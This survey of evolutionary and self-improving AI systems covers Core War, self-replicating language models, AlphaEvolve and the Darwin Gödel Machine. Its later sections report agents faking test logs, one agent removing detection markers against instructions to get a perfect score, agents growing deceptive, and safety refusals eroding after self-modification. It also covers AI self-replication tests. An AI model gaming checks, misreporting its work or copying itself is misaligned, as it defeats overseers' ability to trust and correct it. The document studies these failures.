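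Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, evolved warriors from outside the game in *Digital Red Queen*. They used a small commercial language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and alter the warriors. The paper's title comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals. The algorithm works as follows.

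1. A run begins with one warrior, w₀, which in the main experiment came from a human player.
2. In round t, the language model writes or alters warriors, and MAP-Elites keeps the best of each kind. The kinds depend on how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses.
3. Each candidate fights the earlier champions, w₀ to wₜ₋₁, all in the same memory. Its score is an average over 20 battles with random starting positions.
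4. The best candidate becomes the champion wₜ. It never changes again, and it joins the opponents for the next round.

The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others:

F = Σ (N/T) · (1/n_τ),

where N is the number of warriors at the start, T is the length of the battle in steps, n_τ is the number still alive at step τ, and the sum covers the steps during which the warrior is alive. In a duel where both survive, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5.

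The team first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without any evolution, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7 percent of them on average. Evolution produced one warrior for each opponent, and between them these beat 89.1 percent and beat or tied 96.3 percent. But most were specialised to the opponent they had trained against, and the average one could beat or tie only 27.9 percent of the 294.

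The main experiment had 96 runs, each with a different starting warrior. The team averaged results over 1,920 MAP-Elites archives, which implies 20 rounds per run. It tested the champions in duels against 317 human-written warriors, and the share they could beat or tie rose steadily over the rounds. One champion, which the team chose as an example, beat 80 percent and tied 4 percent. The search hadn't trained against any of the human-written warriors, so these results are good evidence that a growing list of opponents produces more general fighters.

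A longer list of opponents also reduced cycling, a common problem in coevolution. The number of rock-paper-scissors trios fell by 77 percent when each newcomer faced the last ten champions instead of only the latest. Kumar and colleagues call the ten-champion version the full algorithm, so in 20-round runs the later newcomers presumably didn't face all their predecessors.

The team also reports that separate runs converged on similar behaviour. It measured each champion's behaviour by its scores against the 317 human-written warriors, and these scores became more alike across the 96 runs as the rounds went on. The team also converted each program's text into a list of numbers that represents its content. The spread of these lists across runs stayed about the same, so the code was not converging. Different programs were coming to perform similarly, as birds and bats evolved wings separately.

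The convergence is weak. It shows up only in statistics over many runs, and if the fitted trend holds, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Improvement alone may also explain some of it. If every champion beats most of the same 317 opponents, their lists of scores have to look alike, even if the champions win in different ways.

As in the older case reports, the search found faults in its simulator. Kumar and colleagues had to modify the Core War software to handle edge cases that the language model's programs exploited, such as numbers that grew exponentially.

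### How a language model could reproduce

The language model in Digital Red Queen writes the candidates but does not reproduce. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether a language model could itself evolve. As with robots, evolution requires inherited differences as well as reproduction.

The easiest way for a model to reproduce is to copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A computer can copy the file exactly, so the model doesn't evolve. Suppose two different models each start with 100 copies, and the second spreads twice as fast. After ten rounds of copying, the second outnumbers the first by about a thousand to one. Selection has made the second model more common, but it can't produce a better one, because every copy is identical to its original.

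Hintze compared this with four other possibilities.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but can't evolve |
| Train a new model from a "genome", a text containing the training program | The text | Errors when the parent writes out the text | Replicates, and selection improves it |
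| Copy the weights with random changes | The altered weights | A mutation step in the copying program | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teach a new model using the parent's output | The genome and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in the parent's output | Copies the genome well but loses much of the knowledge |
| Copy the weights, then train the copy on an inherited collection of texts | The weights and the texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

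The second method was the main proof of concept. The model was tiny, with about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained only to write out its genome. An isolated environment, which Hintze calls the box, ran the genome as a program. The program trained a new model, which wrote out the genome again. Because a language model chooses each character with some randomness, it sometimes makes mistakes.

Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and collected 20 offspring texts from the model in each generation. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14. The other 17 offspring all had errors that stopped them from working, since almost any change breaks a short program. The model could therefore reproduce, but the test hadn't shown that it could pass on a mutation. Hintze then added comments to the genome. The computer copies these but never runs them. A mutation in one comment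 appeared in all 20 offspring of the mutant, and in all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

Claude Opus 5.5 had written the original genome. When Hintze gave models a description of the box, five of nine leading models wrote a genome that worked for at least two generations, as did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models. None of the eighteen models that ran on local hardware succeeded. Opus 5.5 was one of the four leading models that failed; its provider's filter blocked the direct request.

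### What selection did to the replicators

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started with a replicator that was bad at it. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Each of the 100 members of the population received the same computing budget B, spent C of it on training, and used the rest to produce offspring at a cost of R each:

k = (B − C)/R, rounded down.

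The first replicator had a budget of 40 units. Training used 15.6 and each offspring used 1, so it had 24 offspring. The next generation was drawn at random from all the replicators' offspring, which favoured replicators that produced many working offspring. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen to 92 percent. The improvement came from two mutations that each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings and happened to make the model learn its genome better. The experiment followed a single population, so it shows that selection can improve such replicators, but not how reliably.

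An earlier version of the experiment picked parents by how little compute they had used to train their models, and the score didn't include whether their offspring worked. Eventually a mutant appeared that barely trained its model. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population went extinct in generation 18.

Hintze also gave some replicators extra material to carry. One genome contained 100 facts that the model could recall when prompted, but its score depended only on copying accurately and efficiently. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained mutations and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Another genome carried a controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and its score depended on how well the controller played. The controller played perfectly after 107 steps, but parts of the genome that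 didn't affect the score decayed, including part of the code that varied the controller. A safety rule carried in the same way would presumably decay too, unless breaking it made the replicator less successful.

Copying weights with random changes worked much less well. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, again scoring them on the block-catching game. The working replicators improved from 50 percent to an average of at most 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

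Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, two stray characters had turned the mutation command into a comment. A replicator with this fault spreads because its offspring have no harmful mutations, but its descendants can't improve either. Hintze then assigned a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent, and all 80 populations in that test died out.

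Tierra's programs died out when they made too many copying errors, and Hintze's frozen populations stopped evolving when they made none. Selection on copying alone pushes digital replicators towards error-free copying, which they can achieve. Organisms can't copy their genes perfectly, so biological evolution never stops for this reason.

### Teaching a larger model

Hintze also tried reproduction with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is among the smallest available, with 600 million parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so repeating that training for one offspring would take about 10²³ operations. Instead, the parent generated text, and a new model that started with random weights learned to imitate it.

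The offspring learned the genome much better than it learned the parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens, most of the texts it generated were working genomes. After two billion, it had recovered only about a third of the parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests. One fitted curve levels off at about 41 percent, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the final level is uncertain. The offspring did worst on text unlike the parent's usual output.

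Training that offspring took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. Training an offspring on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Hintze concludes that evolving good copies of large models this way is infeasible for now, though cheaper hardware and better algorithms could change that. Model size is another obstacle, because the smallest model that could write a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the one that already took days to train.

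The untested method in the last row of the table would avoid most of this computation, because the offspring starts with its parent's weights and needs only a little more training. It would also pass on what the parent had learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to show that populations with such inheritance adapt faster than those relying on selection alone when learning is effective enough.

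### A market that selects instructions

Changing a model's instructions can change its behaviour, so a population of models with fixed weights can evolve through their instructions alone. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), all the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

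Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged it 1 unit for every token it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each of them, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they couldn't plan around either.

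In the first market, an agent with accuracy a gains 100 − 500(1 − a) units per round on average, so it breaks even at 80 percent accuracy. In the second, it has to use no more than 100 tokens to avoid a loss. At the start, agents were right about 37 percent of the time and used about 310 tokens, so a typical one went bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
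|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No market, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

These are averages over ten runs of each condition. In the market with fines, prompts with instructions to work step by step and check calculations became more common. In the market with token charges, the successful prompts required silence, and one described the agent as "a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

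Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, and selection for short answers removed the working. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because this link was already well known. The experiment demonstrates how selection on one trait can damage another, but an engineer could have predicted the result, and links that nobody knows about would be more dangerous.

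The condition with random replacement makes the evidence much stronger. Accuracy also rose in that condition, though not significantly, which suggests that the language model tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. Selection therefore can't explain all of the improvement in the market with fines, where token use did not rise significantly more than it did without a market. But the collapse in the other market went against the model's tendency to elaborate, so selection is the best explanation for it.

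The agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026), by contrast, had information about their own performance. They competed for contracts and rewrote their own strategies, and they became more deceptive even where honest strategies could have worked. This is closer to individual learning than the market experiment, in which the population changed without any agent learning.

### From closed worlds to open networks

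A closed world lets researchers establish causes that would be very hard to isolate elsewhere. They can record every ancestor, repeat a run from the same start, or remove selection and keep everything else the same. Ray, for example, switched off mutation and let 20 kinds of host program compete. After 30 million instructions, eight were left. When he added one parasite to the same starting community, 16 kinds survived, including the parasite. The experiments also show that certain conditions are enough for evolution, but not how often those conditions occur on the internet, because the experimenters created them.

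How well programs can evolve depends heavily on the programming language. Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutations, and he doubted that programs in ordinary machine code, which is more fragile, could evolve much. He still thought it unwise to try, since an evolving computer virus might be very hard to eradicate. His doubt is less convincing now that language models can supply the mutations.

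Even Ray's later experiment on the internet, Network Tierra, confined its programs. They could move only between computers whose owners had installed the Tierra software, and they could not access anything else on those computers. According to the press report *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, the programs at first became simpler, but more complex ones evolved after a programmer found bugs in the code for their sensory system.

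On an open network, a self-copying program would also have to find computers and avoid removal. Its population would grow only if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before somebody deleted it. None of these experiments measured that number under realistic conditions. Pilgrim and colleagues kept the population at 20 by replacing every bankrupt agent, while Ray and Hintze supplied the computing time and nobody tried to remove the programs.

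Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves address only part of this. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests, which left out some security steps. Those steps would help determine b. Exact copies would not evolve unless people or the models later changed the copies' weights or instructions.

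## Evolved designs in use: antennas, neural networks and algorithms

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, which carried radio antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The antennas had to handle circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel, across a wide range of directions and frequencies. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary design of an X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission*, call this combination the most challenging requirement.

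Hornby, Lohn and Linden describe two versions of the search. In one, the genotype was a tree of building instructions for extending, turning and splitting a wire, and in the other it was a list of numbers. A simulator estimated how each wire shape would radiate, and the fitness function penalised a weak signal in any of the required directions. The tree-based version also penalised power that the antenna would reflect towards the transmitter.

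The winning designs looked like badly bent paper clips. The mission's antenna contractor had designed a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires wind around an axis in a regular spiral. The team built the best antenna from each search, and both outperformed the helix. In tests on a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair of helices.

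The antennas then had to pass flight qualification, which tests whether hardware can survive a launch and work in space. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues wrote at the time that success would make theirs the first evolved hardware in space. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, the satellites' planned orbit changed during these tests, so they needed a different pattern of coverage. The team adjusted the fitness function, ran the search again and had a new prototype in about four weeks. That speed is an advantage of automated design, but the team needed a new antenna because the first search had not rewarded designs that would also work in other orbits.

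### Neural architecture search

A neural network's architecture is its arrangement of layers and connections, which engineers normally choose before training sets the weights. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides automated architecture design into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can represent. The search strategy, which may be evolution, decides which architecture to try next, and the performance estimate predicts how accurate that architecture will be.

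Most search spaces are narrower than this suggests. People usually fix the network's overall plan and use the search to design only a small block, or cell, that the network repeats many times.

The estimate must require little computation, because fully training every candidate can take thousands of GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). A search can stop training early or extrapolate from the first part of the learning curve. It can also use weight sharing, which means training one large network that contains all the candidates and scoring each candidate with the weights of its part. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, put the computation needed for methods of this kind at a tenth to a thousandth of that for full training, but the estimates are less accurate.

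In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to write descriptions of others. They trained each network it described on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used its accuracy as the reward. The search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives the same total for an early search on CIFAR-10 and compares it with 27 GPU-days for a later evolutionary search.

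Esteban Real and colleagues, also at Google, introduced regularised evolution in 2018. Each step takes a random sample from a population of architectures, mutates a copy of the most accurate one in the sample, trains the copy and deletes the oldest architecture in the population, however accurate it is. Training is partly random, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a lucky score. It is still deleted when it becomes the oldest, and its line continues only if its descendants also score well. The search produced AmoebaNet, the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

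In 2020 Real and colleagues removed most of the expert knowledge from the search space. In their system, AutoML-Zero, each candidate was a program with three parts, for setup, prediction and learning, all of which started empty. Mutation added, removed and altered basic mathematical operations. Evolution rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, then found refinements such as averaging the weights over the course of training. The tasks were very small, and people still chose which operations the programs could use.

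Another method from 2018, DARTS, replaced the population with gradients. Instead of picking one operation for each connection in a cell, it uses a weighted mixture of all of them:

ō(x) = Σ wₒ · o(x), with wₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′),

where x is the input, o is one of the possible operations, and the second sum runs over all of them. Gradient descent adjusts the α values together with the network's weights. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest α.

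### Random search as a rival

Li and Talwalkar tested how much these strategies added. They tried architectures at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. Their best error on CIFAR-10 was 2.85 percent, compared with a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, a leading weight-sharing method. DARTS still did better, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. They also examined 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods. They could not exactly reproduce any of them, because each lacked some of the code, random seeds or documentation.

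Random search works this well only if random architectures are already good. Suppose the error rates in a search space are normally distributed with a mean of 3.0 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best of 100 random architectures will average about 2.75 percent error and the best of 10,000 about 2.6 percent, so testing a hundred times as many architectures lowers the error by less than 0.15 points. Engineers would gain more by improving the training procedure or the overall plan enough to lower the mean to 2.8 percent.

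*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) similarly reports that good results in the DARTS search space depended more on the overall structure and training procedure than on the particular operations. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) therefore recommends comparing every new method with random search and with a single random architecture, which involves no search.

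Evolution did far better than random search in AutoML-Zero's search space, where almost no random program learns anything. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) therefore goes too far in concluding that architecture search "by and large does not work". But where experts had already filled the search space with good designs, those experts deserve most of the credit for the results.

### How AlphaEvolve works

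Language models can propose changes to a whole program, so they don't need a fixed list of operations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that uses them this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its procedure in *AlphaEvolve*.

1. The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
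2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background that the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model proposes replacements for particular pieces of the parent's code. The 2025 version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to generate many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better ones.
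5. The evaluation function scores the new program. It can start with easy tests, so that poor candidates drop out before the expensive ones.
6. Promising programs go into the database, which combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", populations that evolve largely separately. The procedure then returns to step 2.

The same loop can search for neural architectures. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent program trains an image classifier with three blocks of layers. The language model proposes a larger network with six blocks and a different training algorithm, and the evaluation function then tests the new program.

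FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. To test whether evolution helped, the team gave the language model the same initial program every time. Averaged over three runs, the results were clearly worse on both problems tested.

### What it has done for Google

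AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that could also be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices dated from 1969 and needed 49. AlphaEvolve's engineering results are more useful for judging evolved designs in practice, because Google put several of them into use.

One concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while it still has processor capacity to spare, or the reverse, and the remainder goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

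−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the highest score is best. A machine with c = m = 0.5 scores −3. If it had five times as much free memory, m would be 0.1 and the score would fall to −5.8, because the job would use up processor capacity much faster than memory.

The search scored formulas in a simulator that used historical data. Google then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, and introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results, and showed that the formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity on average. A bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because Borg considers only machines that can run the job. Engineers can also read the formula, which was one reason Google preferred it to a solution from deep reinforcement learning.

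To speed up model training, AlphaEvolve changed how a program divides large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. It did not change the arithmetic, so the answers stayed correct. The team timed candidates on real chips, using half of a set of typical matrix sizes for the search and the other half to test the result. The program ran 23 percent faster on average, which shortened the training of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve is built on, by 1 percent.

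In a more modest result from 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention program, part of the core computation in language models, by 32 percent. The search tested every change on random inputs, but this can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

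### Newer results and open successors

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design TPUs. In Spanner, Google's distributed database, it cut the extra data written to storage by 20 percent. It also improved a neural network for planning the flow of power through electricity grids, raising the share of cases with workable solutions from 14 percent to more than 88 percent. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to computing on encrypted data. In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

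Scoring can also include mathematical proof. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof, to improve quantum algorithms for fusion energy and chemistry. A valid proof covers every case its statement describes, not just the cases someone tested.

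Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* reports a record packing of 26 circles in a square after only 150 samples. The system also designed a formula for training mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised parts. The formula helps spread the work among the parts, and it beat an established one on seven benchmarks. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

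As with architecture search, these systems may not outperform simple baselines. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method, which samples many separate programs from a language model and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of working programs from the previous round regardless of score, matched or beat it on six. The paper ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences could be due to chance.

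The way people state a problem can matter more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, also found that a good formulation could decide whether the search succeeded.

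More elaborate search may still help on some problems, such as finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four open systems. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The team also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 evaluations each. This matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 comparisons, so the later stages of many runs may be an inefficient way to tune these settings.

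The same study found cases of overfitting, in which a program does well on the tests used in the search but badly on others. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the programming-contest problems examined. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points. Google uses separate data for its data-centre and training programs, which guards against overfitting.

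### Security of searched architectures

Architecture searches usually score networks only on accuracy, so they don't select for resistance to attack. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten search methods, including AmoebaNet and DARTS, with seven hand-designed networks. One attack tried to make the networks misclassify images by changing the images too slightly for people to notice. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded against the searched networks more than 90 percent of the time when the target was the class the network ranked second, and more than 75 percent when the target was the class ranked last. The hand-designed networks were more resistant.

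The searched networks also tended to share weaknesses. Attacks using more than 300 of 1,000 test images succeeded against seven of them, compared with fewer than ten images for the hand-designed networks. In other tests, attackers could more easily plant hidden triggers in the searched networks, copy their behaviour or work out which images they had been trained on. When a fifth of the training labels in a harder dataset were wrong, the searched networks lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.

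Pang and colleagues trace this to the cheap scoring. Many searches judge a network after very little training, which favours networks that learn quickly. Such networks tend to have a smooth loss, meaning that their error changes gradually, and gradients that are similar from one example to the next. Before training, the gradients of the searched networks varied less than a hundredth as much as those of the hand-designed ones. This helps an attacker, who can repeatedly apply the update

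x ← x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ),

where x is the image, ℓ is the network's error and ε is a small step. Training follows gradients to change the weights and reduce the error, while the attack follows them to change the image and increase it. Reliable gradients make both easier.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the search from those of the search space. In some tests, networks drawn at random from the same kind of space fit the pattern less closely, which suggests that how the searches select networks matters. Pang and colleagues reduced the vulnerability somewhat by using deeper cells and fewer connections that skip layers, but with some loss of accuracy and a longer search.

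Other studies found mixed results. In 2021 Devaguptapu and colleagues found that networks designed by search were more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger datasets and harder tasks. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested all 6,466 distinct architectures in a standard search space. Even networks with the same number of parameters differed considerably in how accurate they remained under attack. These results suggest that a search could find much more robust architectures if its score included resistance to attack, though the study did not repeat Pang's comparison with hand-designed networks.

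### The people around the search

A computer could score all the designs that went into service, and people decided whether to use the results. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users must supply working code and define the measures of success. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because the system can't score the results by itself. These designs are therefore poor evidence about searches with vague goals or systems that deploy their own results without review.

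Finding a good scoring function can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve, discovering constraints they hadn't stated and scoring functions that would lead to valid solutions. Karl Sims had to do similar work when his virtual creatures reached high speeds by falling over.

Most failures are missing from the published record, as with the older case reports. The mathematical results are a partial exception, because Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of more than 50 problems and improved on it in about 20 percent. Google DeepMind's 2026 review lists more than a dozen successful applications and no unsuccessful ones. Without the number of projects attempted, nobody outside the company can tell how often the system produces something useful, or how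 many evolved programs reviewers rejected before release.

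## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite themselves

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which alters programs that people give it, a self-modifying agent changes its own code, instructions, memory or tools and keeps the changes for later tasks. In most experiments so far, the language model inside the agent has stayed the same and only the software around it has changed. That software determines which tools the model can use, what information it receives and how many attempts it gets at a task.

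In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would be an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any real system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each rewrite instead of requiring a proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system begins with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and the system then proceeds in rounds.

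1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working children are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes one new feature, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
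4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the most promising agents get a longer test.
5. An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents' new features included editing part of a file instead of overwriting it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

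Two comparisons support the design. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad edit made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

The improvements also carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of a SWE-bench sample, while the original agent solved 19 percent with the same model. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent.

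People still set the language model and the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure based on whole branches of the family tree, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### A perfect score from a disabled check

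When the prompt became very long, the language model in these agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as text, without calling the tool. In one case it produced a log showing that tests had passed, although they had never been run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its code had passed.

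The team ran the system for 150 rounds to fix this fault. The agent's software put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted the tool use as made up. Agent 96 reduced the problem somewhat and scored 1.67 out of 2. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. The second modification removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the fault remained but the scoring program could no longer detect it.

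This is the same kind of specification gaming as GenProg's deletion of the files that held the correct answers. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the score still depended on markers in code that the agents could edit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in an evolutionary search, a cheating program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and pass its method on to the whole population.

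The archive recorded every agent's parent and the exact changes to its code. When the researchers looked at the edit behind the perfect score, they could see that the markers were gone. Sakana AI says this record let the team catch the problem quickly. But someone still needs a reason to check the record, and here, as in Feldt's aircraft-braking experiment, the reason was a suspiciously good score.

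The evidence is mixed on whether longer optimisation makes cheating more common. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly optimised code. The share of cases in which the visible score improved but performance on the real task didn't rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that cheating fell from 55 to 39 and then 32 percent of 38 test cases across successive agents in a self-improving lineage.

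These results are compatible because the first study kept optimising the same code against the same score, which gave the agents more chances to find a loophole, while the second gave successive agents a type of task that had not been used to select them. The decline was also only from 21 cases to 12, and the study couldn't identify which rewrites caused it.

### Safety before and after self-improvement

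A coding benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent still refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents still do so after changes to each of four parts.

| Route | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models trained themselves on tasks they had generated | The share of safe responses fell in every model tested |
| Memory | A coding agent collected strategies from its past work over three rounds | Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
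| Tools | Agents made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour |
| Workflow | A search spent 20 rounds improving the steps for solving coding problems | Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

In a change that looked harmless, the new version of the workflow produced three independent answers and then combined them or chose between them. It tended to choose more detailed answers. This is sensible for ordinary programming, but the most detailed answer to a malicious request may also be the most harmful.

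Safety declined gradually when models trained themselves, but memory could cause a sudden drop. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The safety measurement used only ten test questions, though the logs make the explanation convincing.

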